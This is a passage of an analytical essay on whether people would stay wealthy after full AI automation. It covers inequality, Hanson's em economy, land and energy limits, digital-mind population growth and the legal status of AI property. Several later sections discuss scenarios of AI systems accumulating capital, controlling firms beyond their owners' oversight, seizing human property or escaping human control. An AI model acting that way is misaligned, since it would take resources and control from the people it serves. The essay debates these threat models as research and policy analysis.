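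Trammell also predicts that as wealth becomes more concentrated, fewer companies will go public because raising money from the public will no longer be worth the trouble. That hadn't happened by late 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May and still sold 1.127 billion shares to new investors six months later. Those investors got a claim on future profits but little control. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors.

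AI might narrow the gap in returns between large and small investors by making secret technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Trammell notes that where large investors earn more, ordinary people would gain by handing their money to a few of them for a share of the profits, if the fees were low enough and they could make those investors keep their promises. A few people might then manage nearly all capital without owning it.

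### New firms and new fortunes

Inequality has also been limited because new people keep getting rich. Anthropic's seven founders started the company in 2021, and by the day after its shares began trading, each held about $20 billion of stock. Its employees had about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. Cameron values all this at nearly $250 billion at the offering price. Much of the company's value therefore went to people who had contributed work and ideas, rather than all of it going to the largest investors of the previous generation.

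Trammell agrees that founders reshuffle wealth today, but he expects this to end with full automation. Machines would then invent new products and run new firms, and the profits would go to whoever owned the machines and supplied the money. Companies could still rise and fall as fast as they do now, but the wealth of an investor who owned a little of each would barely change, because gains on new firms would offset losses on old ones. Reshuffling would continue only if people without capital had something else that new firms needed, and full automation rules out labour.

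Great fortunes might also break up because their owners give them away. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, worth about $114 billion on the second day of trading, although the pledges aren't legally binding. But such gifts don't necessarily spread ownership. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, and a foundation that earned 20% could spend that much and still grow by about 15%. Trammell expects charities that spend slowly to own an increasing part of the economy.

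### Who would end up with nearly everything

In Trammell's account, the eventual owners start out among the richest, save nearly everything and bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving. They also take the right amount of risk. Suppose an investor can make the same bet every year, with equal chances of getting back three times the stake or losing it all. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but the first bad year ruins the investor. Staking half their wealth doubles it in a good year and halves it in a bad one, so it doesn't grow in the long run. Staking a quarter gains them 50% in a good year and loses them 25% in a bad one, so one of each leaves them 12.5% richer.

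A quarter is the best stake for long-run growth in this example, according to a formula called the Kelly rule. Trammell argues that if everyone saves the same fraction and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. Very cautious people fall behind, and most reckless ones go bust.

Inheritance would matter much more than it does now. Today young people save part of their wages for old age, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. After full automation, capital would no longer raise wages, and young people would have only what their parents passed on. If four children split an estate, each would start with a quarter of what an only child would get, and none could make up the difference by working hard. A family that spent its fortune might never recover. Trammell therefore expects more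 use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the money quickly.

He also points out that the old could become much richer than the young. A fortune growing at 18% a year multiplies almost 4,000-fold between its owner's thirtieth and eightieth birthdays. Mowshowitz thinks there may be few inheritances, because such advanced technology would probably cure ageing. That would weaken an inheritance tax, but fortunes would still diverge, since people who never died could compound their savings indefinitely.

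Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from the essay's stated premises. He objects mainly to its unstated ones, especially that people would go on owning most of the capital and that everyone would respect their property. Like Trammell's critic from *Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects AI systems to end up with everything, because they would earn the best returns if they could own property. Trammell's own description of the winners supports this, because it would fit an AI system that had some capital to start with. Such a system needn't spend anything on food or retirement, and Trammell suggests that AI may be able to commit to a plan more easily than people can.

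### Poor countries without cheap labour

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers who could produce far more with modern equipment, so they can grow by importing machines and methods that already exist. If one country has 20 times another's income per person, but the poorer one grows at 5% a year and the richer one at 2%, the gap closes in about a century.

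Full automation would remove this advantage, because a robot factory needs no local workers. Trammell concludes that countries' incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Suppose people in one country own $200,000 of capital each, people in another own $10,000, and both amounts grow by 10% a year. After 48 years they would own about $20 million and $1 million, still a ratio of 20 to one.

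Countries with valuable natural resources might do better. For example, American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates because of its oil. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of income would probably stay small for a long time. Foreigners already own much of what these countries have, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

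A poor country could still catch up by saving more. With returns of 20% a year, it would take about 87 years for a country that saved 90% of its returns to close a 20-to-one gap with a country that saved 70%. Its people would have to live on a tenth of their investment income while they were still poorer, which would be $200 a year at the start if each had $10,000 of capital.

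## Whether a small share of a vast economy is enough to live on

People can fall behind the richest owners without becoming poor, and humanity as a whole may be able to fall behind AI systems without becoming poor either. If AI systems came to own most of the economy, people's share could still be worth more than everything they own today. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since at least 2008 that people could live well in a machine economy without earning anything.

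### People as retirees

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world run by "ems", computer copies of particular human brains. An em can do whatever the copied person could, typically about a thousand times faster, and another copy costs little more than the hardware it runs on. Employers keep copying the few hundred most productive people until wages barely cover the cost of running an em. Human workers can't compete, so they all have to retire.

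In Hanson's account, humans retire rich because they owned everything the em economy grew from. He lists their real estate, stocks, bonds and patents and calls it "a reasonable hope" that they become the retirees of the new world, in a passage quoted in his colleague Bryan Caplan's critical review for Econlib. Hanson's book assumes the economy doubles every month. At that speed, $10,000 in a fund that kept pace with the economy would be worth about $41 million after a year. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he expects the ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, "at least for a while". The whole era might last only a year or two, and he doesn't claim to know what would follow.

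He had already made the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008. He wrote that any small part of the new wealth should let people live comfortably "somewhere", though not in the robot cities. Billions of robots a few millimetres tall might live there in the space of one skyscraper, and they would pay rents that excluded most humans. In a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner cares much more about prices and crime than about whether the locals need workers. Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans* describes a talk in which he tried the analogy on about 70 retired people, who quickly appreciated it.

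Retirement is comfortable for people with savings or a pension. In Hanson's economy, $10,000 doubles twelve times to become $41 million, but about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth to grow.

### Plenty for owners

Hanson and Caplan found they almost agreed when they discussed this future five years before the book came out. As Caplan reported on Econlib (2011), Hanson thought that the tiny fraction of our descendants who weren't robots might keep a high standard of living, while most lived near subsistence. Caplan's version was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon held that human ingenuity keeps overcoming scarcity, so people can grow richer as their numbers rise, whereas Thomas Malthus held that numbers rise until most people can barely survive.

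Hanson and Caplan predict the same human living standards and mainly disagree about whose welfare counts. Hanson regards ems as our descendants, so he cares most about how they live. Caplan replies that if machines have no minds, they don't consume wages, and a small, very rich human population is good news.

But the "people" in Caplan's slogan are property owners. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* rewrote the slogan as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour.

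Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, takes up the same difference between labour and property in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compares workers to horses. For a long time, carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors then took the horses' place. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter for an online reading group, if cheap substitutes for workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and the law protects property, then capital would earn all the income, owners would become very wealthy, and a small fraction of their wealth could support everyone else.

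*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the most confident recent version. Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, published the essay on its website and used it to recruit engineers, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Barnett also wrote the earlier Epoch AI essay on wages falling below subsistence, but he sees no conflict because that essay was only about wages.

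In *Life after work*, humans become "a tiny elite" with trillions of digital workers and robots. The essay's model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens enjoy minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. The essay doesn't mention that Qatari citizens live well partly because their state owns a scarce resource, natural gas, and shares the revenue with them. Much of the country's wealth comes from gas, and without it Qatar would be far poorer, even with the migrants.

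Barnett and colleagues also calculate that if American GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion a year, roughly 13% of the larger GDP. The sum is plausible, but American tax revenue depends heavily on wages, so revenue would rise with GDP only if the government taxed income from the machines instead.

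### Human share times output

The optimistic argument rests on a simple product:

human income = human share × output

Suppose people start with all of the world's income, and output then grows by 30% a year while the human share falls by 10% a year. Human income grows by 17% a year, because 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. After 30 years the human share is about 4%, but output is 2,620 times as large and human income is 111 times as large. World output today is roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $14,600 per person. Multiplying that by 111 gives about $1.6 million per person.

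The result depends on the race between the two rates:

| Annual growth of output | Annual fall in the human share | Human share after 30 years | Human income after 30 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 4.2% | 111 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.04% | about 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.002% | 0.06 |
| 6% | 10% | 4.2% | 0.24 |

In the second row, people as a group keep the income they have now while the rest of the economy grows. This could happen without anyone taking anything from them, for example if they lived on their investments, spent all the returns and never bought more capital. Their share would then shrink by about 23% a year. In the third row, their income falls as well as their share, perhaps because they sell assets to pay their bills.

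The last row shows why the growth rate matters. It ends with the same human share as the first row, but people in the first row are more than 450 times as rich. Caplan thinks that zoning, regulation and shortages of key resources would slow an em economy down, and he would be amazed if it even doubled the world's growth rate, which has been around 3% a year. At double that rate, 6%, a human share that fell by 10% a year would leave people with a quarter of today's income. Growth has to exceed 11% a year to make up for a 10% annual fall in the share. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because AI systems would also pull ahead of people more slowly in a slower economy.

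No one has a good estimate of how fast the human share of the economy would fall. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people in a competitive AI economy would by default keep living comfortably off income from their assets, whatever they owned at the start.

### The cost of supporting everyone

At today's prices, giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people $60,000 a year would cost about $490 trillion. That is roughly four times what the world produces in a year, so no tax could raise it now.

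In an economy a hundred times larger, the same payments, which would give a family of four $240,000 a year, would take about 4% of output. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that size in under 18 years. A human share that fell by 10% a year would then still be about 16% of output, so people could fund the whole programme with about a quarter of their income, even if AI-run organisations contributed nothing. After 30 years, the payments would take less than 4% of human income.

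A good life for everyone would be cheap in a very rich AI economy, though whether anyone would pay for it is a separate question. The human share could become very small before it was too little to cover the cost.

### Land doesn't get cheaper

That sum is in today's prices, which would change. Clothes, medicines and furniture should become very cheap when machines make them, but a fixed resource such as land would not, because the owners of machines would also want land.

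If land rents rise in line with output, then after the 30 years in the first row of the table they are 2,620 times as high, while human incomes are 111 times as high. People who spend the same share of their income on land can then rent only about 4% as much of it as before. Trammell notes that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If that sum grew 111-fold while land prices rose 2,620-fold, it would buy only about 19 acres. That is still far more than a household needs, so a 96% cut in the land people can afford isn't necessarily a disaster.

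How bad it gets depends on how much of the economy's income goes to natural resources. If f is the fraction of their income that people spend on a resource, h is the human share and r is the resource's share of all income, then

part of the resource that people can rent = f × h / r

The share of a resource that people can rent is f × h / r, where h is the human share of all income, f is the fraction of their income that people spend on the resource, and r is the resource's share of all income. Suppose the human share is 4.2% and people spend half of it, or 2.1% of all income, on land and other natural resources. If natural resources earn 5% of all income, as they do now, people can rent 42% of them. If natural resources earn all income, people can rent only 2.1%.

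Trammell thinks the share of income going to natural resources may stay low for a long time, but will "presumably" rise to 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the Earth. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owned the places to put the machines and the energy to run them.

### What a person needs from the Earth

An adult body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. The farms and pastures that produce this food cover about a third of the Earth's land surface, or around 0.6 hectares per person. They take up so much land because crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them, and livestock turn little of their feed into food.

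Other needs take up less room. People now use about 2,400 watts each for heating, transport, industry and everything else. If everyone used 10,000 watts, roughly what an American uses, the total would still be less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Homes that took up 50 square metres of ground per person would cover about 0.3% of the world's land.

People are therefore exposed to land prices mainly through food. If we treat all land as equally valuable, then with a human share of 4.2% and a resource share of 5%, they could keep all of today's farmland by spending about 40% of their income on it. With a resource share of 100%, they could rent only 4.2% of the land with their entire income, or about 770 square metres each. About 300 square metres of very productive wheat field can grow enough calories for one person, so they wouldn't necessarily starve. But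 even though the world would produce thousands of times today's output, they would live on bread and have little money for anything else.

The owners of AI systems might outbid farmers for land, as Barnett warns. The 0.6 hectares that now feed one person could supply some 30,000 watts of electricity if covered with solar panels. If an AI system could do one person's work on 1,000 watts, that land could power 30 such systems.

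New technology might greatly reduce the land needed for food, because solar panels capture far more of the sun's energy than crops do and factories could make food from electricity. Housing physically needs little land too, as the 0.3% figure shows, though a reader of Caplan's 2011 post objected that even then people would need an awful lot of land for it. But people might pay a great deal to live in a particular place. Trammell points out that natural resources earn much more than 5% of income if we count urban land, which is valuable because other people are nearby. People without jobs could move away from expensive cities more easily than workers can, although they might have to leave friends and family behind.

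### How soon the Earth could fill up

According to Trammell and Korinek, the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface provides 5,000 times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would match that sunlight in about 32 years. By the end of the 30-year example, machines and people would already be using about half as much energy as the sunlight provides, which is more than today's solar panels could capture if they covered the whole planet.

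So the first row of the table, with incomes 111 times as high, can't simply be combined with today's low resource share. Output might need far less energy per dollar, as it already does when an economy moves from steel to software. Machines could also collect sunlight in space, or growth could slow down. If none of this happened, natural resources would become scarce and expensive about when the human share fell to 4%. At 10% growth, the same limit would be about 90 years away.

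Expensive land would benefit its owners, and people own nearly all the land today. If AI systems accumulated machines while people kept the land, a rising resource share would push the human share back up. If people owned all natural resources and those resources earned all income, the human share would be 100%. That economy would resemble Qatar more closely than the Mechanize essay's army of digital workers does. It wouldn't help people without land, who would be paying rent to human landlords instead of to machines. The same reader of Caplan's post wrote that anyone with enough land for food and living space would be fine, but everyone else would struggle to pay rent.

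Someone worried about absolute living standards might therefore care more about who holds a few hundred square metres per person than about the total human share.

### More people, or more copies

The sums so far are for 8.2 billion people. Bostrom warns that if every new being receives resources from a common pool, the population will tend to grow until each has barely enough, because those most inclined to reproduce leave the most descendants, who tend to share the inclination. This could happen with humans alone, but it would happen much faster with digital minds.

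Human population growth would take a long time to use up the gains in income. The world's population has never grown by much more than 2% a year, while human income in the first row of the table grows by 17%. The danger would come after economic growth had stopped. A 111-fold gain in income per person would then last about 470 years if population grew by 1% a year, or about 240 years if it grew by 2%. There is no sign of such a trend now, as birth rates are falling in most of the world. One of Caplan's readers suggested that artificial wombs might change this by letting a few people who want enormous families have them.

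Population growth among digital minds could cancel the 111-fold gain in a week rather than centuries. If they had the same right to support as people and each copied itself once a day, their population would double seven times in that week, growing 128-fold.

Expansion into space would only delay the problem. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. A population that doubles at regular intervals will eventually outgrow that volume.

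*Superintelligence 18*, Grace's notes on the next part of the chapter, quotes Bostrom's description of the worst outcome for humans. Most people might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that would exist. Grace thinks this unlikely. She argues that people would do well if they had some capital, kept most of it and didn't multiply too much, and she doesn't think any of these conditions is very likely to fail. Her judgement seems reasonable for biological humans over a century or so. It is less reassuring over the longer periods Bostrom has in mind, or where copies can claim support.

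The remedy he mentions is to make parents provide for their offspring out of their own resources. A family that made a thousand copies of itself would then have to divide its wealth a thousand ways, and its neighbours would lose nothing. A reader of *Superintelligence 18* worked out a version in which each lineage receives one basic income and one vote, however many copies it contains. Others objected that copies grow apart and may want to leave, and that children would need rights against the rest of their family. The reader eventually proposed an annual quota for new independent families, set according to economic growth. Hanson, who took part in the discussion, said that universal abundance is only possible with strong limits on population growth.

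The remedy also conflicts with guaranteed support for everyone. Today, parents with more children have less to spend on each child's education and leave each a smaller inheritance. Trammell argues that permanently limiting the gap between the highest and the typical income would weaken this restraint on having children, and that the descendants of whoever had the most children would then dominate the future. A payment of $60,000 for every newborn protects children whose parents own nothing, but it also creates the common pool that Bostrom warns about. For humans, a government would have generations to notice a problem and adjust the payment, but if digital minds were included, it would have to decide who counts as a person before it made the first payment.

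### Having plenty and having less than others

If the land lasts and the population stays stable, people could have all the food, medicine and living space they need while owning a very small share of the economy. They might still object to their reduced role. Hanson reports in an exchange on Econlib (2016) that his audiences complained about humans no longer being "at the center of action", even when they understood that people could own most of the em (brain emulation) world for a while. Caplan found this complaint silly, writing that nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars themselves.

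The comparison works as long as people are the majority shareholders. With 4% of the shares, they would be small investors, who may receive good dividends but can be outvoted on everything, including whether to keep paying them.

In daily life, AI systems' wealth would bother people most when people and AI systems wanted the same scarce things. Hanson's 2009 post distinguishes goods that get worse as more people use them from those that get cheaper with more users. Newcomers make you worse off if they crowd your hiking trail, but they may bring better restaurants if they share your taste in food. An AI system that wanted only electricity and computer chips would affect the price of land but wouldn't compete for a good restaurant table or a place in the local choir.

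People may still compare themselves with machines. When Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, vulnerable ones with a lower status than humans, described as short, stupid and short-lived. One class of undergraduates is limited evidence, but their answers suggest that being richer than people are today might not make up for having a lower status than machines.

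People also compare themselves with each other, and work is one of the main ways they do it. Caplan complained that Hanson wrote almost nothing in his book about how status would change among humans once they all lived in leisure, or how happy they would be. Grace is fairly optimistic. In *Superintelligence 17*, she writes that students and people who live in luxury seem to manage well enough, while unemployed people probably suffer because they have lost a source of respect. She expects that loss to fade in a world where nobody wins respect by earning money.

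The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that no people could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread". He found the prospects very depressing, judging by how the wealthy classes of his day behaved. The article also mentions aristocrats who enjoyed the arts, athletes who devote their lives to sport, and retired people who do a little of everything. Bostrom imagines AI systems that are better than parents at raising children, which would take away even the unpaid work that makes many people feel needed. The Economist's examples of leisure, good and bad, come from societies in which most people still had to work, so they are a poor guide to how people would feel if nobody's work were needed.

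## Whether human owners would keep what they own

A small share of a vast economy can support people only if they keep it. AI systems could lawfully acquire most of the new wealth, until human property was a tiny part of the total. People could also keep legal title to their property while others controlled it, or someone could seize it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects humans to lose most of their economic power even if peace and the rule of law hold and humans start out owning all the capital. He thinks the same thing happened to Europe's landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution.

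### How wealth could pass to newcomers

Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories, canals and railways then earned more than land and, unlike land, could multiply, so industrialists who had started with very little overtook the landowners. Beren expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps computing power or AI systems. The people who own most of today's capital wouldn't automatically own the new kinds, because switching is costly and it is hard to know in advance what to invest in.

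Beren doubts that anyone can own a little of everything, which would be the obvious way for owners to keep their share of a growing economy. Index funds hold established companies, but much of the growth comes from new ones, and no fund can buy a piece of every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. Some new firms also barely need investors. An early industrialist, for example, might borrow enough to build one factory and use its profits to build more. This point about investors fits AI badly so far, since Anthropic has raised huge private funding rounds.

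Owners also fail to collect everything their property could earn. Suppose people rent computing clusters to two AI-run firms, and one can make $100 an hour with a cluster while the other can make $60. Owners who knew which firm was which would charge each the full amount. If they can't tell the firms apart, they do best by charging both $60, and the better firm keeps $40 an hour to invest for itself. Feudal landlords rarely had this problem, because they knew what a field yielded and one tenant farmer was much like another. But they didn't know what a factory site was worth to someone who understood factories, and Beren thinks people would be just as ignorant about an AI economy.

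### A leak of 1%

If the human share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of growth, after n rounds it is 0.99^n of its original size, which is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. Beren thinks the actual loss per round is much bigger, because established owners probably capture less than half of the value in today's economy. If they lost half their share each round, they would have less than 1% of it left after seven rounds.

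How much people keep depends heavily on how long a round is. If each round is one doubling of the economy, and energy use doubles with it, then after about 12 rounds the economy would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. By then, a leak of 1% per round would leave people with 89% of the economy, while a leak of 50% would leave them with 0.02%. So the argument holds only if the leak is large, and nobody has measured how large it would be.

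Beren's guess about today's economy doesn't settle whether human owners would keep their wealth. When a founder overtakes an old fortune today, wealth moves between people, so the human share stays at 100%. The calculation also leaves out any wealth that flows back to people from AI systems. If people lost 1% of their share each round but received 0.1% of what AI systems held, through rents or taxes, the human share would level off at about 9%.

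### What happened to the landowners

Britain's great landowners were still among the richest people in the country a century after the first cotton mills. Many profited from industry because they owned coal, or land that growing towns needed. Farm rents fell from the late 1870s, when railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, and inheritance taxes later pushed many families to sell land. Families with land in cities did far better. The Duke of Westminster's family is still one of the richest in Britain, thanks to its property in central London.

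The landowners lost their dominance slowly, and foreign grain and taxes were major causes, so Beren's leak explains at most part of the decline. His readers disagreed about how the heirs had fared. One said the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another objected that this counts only the families who still have titles, whereas eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3–4 million nobles, about 2% of its population. Neither had figures for what became of a typical landowning family. Beren thinks many of the descendants live no worse than they would have without industry, because they have modern medicine and can travel.

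People might have much less time to adapt than the landowners did. Britain's economy doubled two or three times in the century before farm rents fell. An economy growing 30% a year would double that many times in five to eight years.

### Owners who don't decide

Even people who kept all their shares might have little say over the companies they owned. Managers concentrate on one company, while an investor who owns a little of everything has hardly any reason to study each firm and couldn't follow its internal politics anyway. Beren argues that in practice shareholders can do little more than stop the worst abuses. AI managers would know more than human ones, work faster and coordinate better with each other, so people could lose control long before they lost ownership.

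Caplan and Hanson also disagree about this. Reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), Caplan asked readers to imagine that subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Nobody would call them marginalised, he wrote, even if none of them ever ran a company, because they would be "ultimately in charge". Replying to a reader who, like Caplan, expected humans to stay in control, Hanson pointed to how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today.

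One of Beren's readers argued that good enough alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, would solve the problem. If aristocrats who held some percentage of the capital had also had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer, their own industrialists would have told them exactly what a factory site was worth. With aligned AI systems, people could likewise keep most of the capital even if some independent AI systems were competing with them.

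Beren's own remedy is to keep AI systems as tools and prevent the rise of independent ones that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He sees little commercial reason to build them. Another reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't. That is a good reason to expect AI systems that work on projects for years, but those projects can still belong to the systems' owners.

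### Whether AI systems could own anything

AI systems can lawfully dilute human ownership only if the law lets them own things. At present an AI system can't hold shares or sue in its own name. Growiec and colleagues list ways around this. Governments might grant AI systems legal personhood, or companies might authorise them to make agreements on the company's behalf. AI systems might also use human "puppets" to hold assets for them, or break the law.

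Caplan doubts that governments would grant AI systems many rights. In Econlib (2017), he offered to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job. He also bet that the United States wouldn't extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AI systems.

If the law barred AI systems from owning property and governments could enforce the ban, people would own 100% of the economy on paper. Mowshowitz objects that AI systems could then hardly do business. He probably overstates the difficulty, because a purchasing manager spends a company's money without owning any of it. But the ban wouldn't guarantee that people controlled what they owned. An AI-run company could reinvest all its profits, and its human shareholders would own a growing fortune without ever receiving a dividend.

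A ban might also make violence more likely. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's law, people and AI systems are probably in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would do great harm. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as companies already can, so that both sides would gain more from peace.

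Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, has a similar proposal. In *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), he said that Salib and Goldstein imagine AI systems that still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres, but he wants his version to work even when people have no labour to sell. He would give property rights only to AI systems with fairly consistent goals, which he thinks today's systems lack. Systems with these rights could refuse work, earn wages, and buy land or shares. People could no longer own these systems, but they could own everything else, including the companies that make them.

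Companies would still need to recover the cost of training and running their AI systems. Assadi says in *The case for AI property rights* that they would have to persuade the systems to hand over some of their wages to cover it. He sees this as an extra reason for companies to solve alignment.

The rights that make seizure less likely would also allow people's share of capital to shrink lawfully, and Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with all the capital that way. People could still benefit, since their income can rise while their share falls.

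### Two economies side by side

In the "dual" economy of Growiec and colleagues, AI-owned capital grows faster than human-owned capital. If AI systems start with 1% of all capital and theirs grows by 20% a year while human-owned capital grows by 10%, the two are equal after about 53 years. After a century, people own only 1.6% of the total, even though their capital is almost 14,000 times as large as at the start.

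This result depends entirely on the gap in growth rates. In the paper, the gap arises because people keep running their own part of the economy, at most with AI as a tool, while the AI part no longer needs them. But people could presumably hire the same AI systems to run their factories. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay arguing that everyone would have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return. If people and AI systems both earned 20% a year, and people reinvested 90% of their earnings while AI systems reinvested everything, the human share would still be about 95% after a century.

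So the human share would depend mostly on whether people could get AI help as good as the help AI systems gave themselves. Trammell's view that new firms would stop reshuffling wealth also depends on people owning the AI systems that start those firms. An AI system that owned itself and started a firm would compete with the people who already held wealth.

Growiec and colleagues add that two growing economies on one planet might clash over energy, land or minerals, which could lead the AI systems to stop respecting human property.

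### Why machines might respect human property

Hanson expects people to be safe mainly because AI systems would need property law for their own dealings. In *Prefer law to values*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that if they use the same law with each other as with people, people could have "a long and prosperous future". His book compares this to how we treat retirees. Younger people don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they know and like many retirees.

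This is also why he wants uploads, or ems, to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else rather than live apart. But he concedes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that everyone outside a small group could always agree to rob or kill its members.

Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where the property is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide it among themselves. He thinks they don't because everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, he says, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

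Filan doubts that the comparison works, because Alaskans produce things and resemble other Americans. After full automation people would produce nothing, so AI systems could draw a clear line between useful owners and useless ones. Assadi replies that today's useful AI systems will become obsolete too, so an older model with some savings wouldn't want a rule that the useless lose everything. Filan answers that engineers might keep upgrading an AI system in ways that don't work for a human brain, in which case it needn't fear becoming useless. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded as well, for example as digital copies.

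The fear of being next also depends on AI systems seeing people as part of their own group. Mowshowitz thinks they might take human property while respecting each other's, and points out that wealthy groups without power have often lost their property this way. European settlers in North America and Australia had strict property law among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

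*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that the law would protect people as long as most of society, weighted by power, stayed committed to it. If that commitment holds today for reasons that would apply to any group of agents that trade with each other, people are probably safe. But if it depends on human empathy or conformity, AI systems might not share it.

### A small risk, repeated

Caplan's reply to Hanson is that ems would have far too many chances to change their minds. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the risk would be around 40% per human year. That corresponds to about 100 em generations:

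1 − 0.995^100 = 0.39

Ems that run a thousand times as fast as people would experience each of those generations as ten years. After two human years, the total risk would be 63%. To keep the total under 1% in the first year, the risk per generation would have to be below 1 in 10,000.

The risk also accumulates for AI systems that aren't copies of people, but more slowly. If developers released four new generations a year and each carried a 0.5% risk, the cumulative risk would reach 63% after 50 years.

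Caplan's calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent and equal. He expects the risk to grow over time, although it could shrink, since a legal system that had already lasted 50 generations might be sturdier than a new one. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that ems would soon develop their own identity and social circles, while people lived off wealth they no longer helped to produce. That would also weaken the personal ties in Hanson's comparison with retirees. If an em took a week off to visit a human friend, about ten minutes would pass for the friend.

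In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he called a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope" and never told people not to worry. Caplan doesn't expect a seizure either, because he thinks employers would copy the most obedient workers, so ems would be docile and people would stay in charge. His 40% warning applies to ems with ordinary human ambitions and loyalties.

### Whether property law would survive at all

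In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it implausible that AI would become able to do everything and yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks AI escaping human control is more realistic. If abundance did arrive peacefully, he expects that people's ideas about property would change considerably.

Trammell and Patel explore what follows if Piketty's model holds in a world where capital drives growth, and they don't try to account for everything else that advanced AI might change. Thompson's objection makes their conclusion less useful as a forecast, but it doesn't refute their conditional reasoning about inequality.

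A comment under *On owning galaxies* argues that the survival of property rights is one possibility among many. The commenter says that nobody gets anything if AI systems turn out misaligned. If they are aligned, they will probably follow their developers' instructions, and no company has a reason to build an AI that redistributes all wealth for the good of humanity. Obedient AI might therefore preserve existing fortunes, at least until someone with authority over it instructs it otherwise.

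Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects the state to take the owners' property. He describes a pyramid with AI systems and robots doing all the work at the bottom and the state at the top. Between them is a very thin layer of rich owners, who no longer run the companies, command the army or staff the government. Their wealth consists of legal claims that only the state can enforce. In a war for its survival, the state would want their factories, and they could not stop it from taking them. A few entries in a government database would change, and the same AI systems would be building missiles the next day.

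This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument from Russian history. Seizing property ruined production in Russia because people stopped working, but Borretti's machines would keep working. Borretti doesn't think the officials would be safe either, because they would be the slowest part of any decision, and states that relied on AI instead would win wars.

Borretti admits that he may not convince readers who think the rich already control the state. Governments at war have also sometimes compensated owners, as Britain did when it requisitioned ships and land in the Second World War. Borretti also assumes that the machines would obey the government rather than their owners or the courts. If the AI systems at an arms manufacturer took orders only from its lawful shareholders, the government couldn't get missiles built just by changing the owners' names in a database.

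## Whether owners would provide for people who own nothing

People without property would need someone else to pay for their food and housing, whether private owners kept the machines or a state took them over. An economy 100 times the size of today's could give everyone $60,000 a year for about 4% of its output. The owners could easily afford that, but they would also need a reason to pay.

Today the rich and powerful have several reasons to look after other people. They need workers and customers, they fear revolt, some of them simply care, and voters can remove politicians from office. Full automation would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

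### Workers and taxpayers

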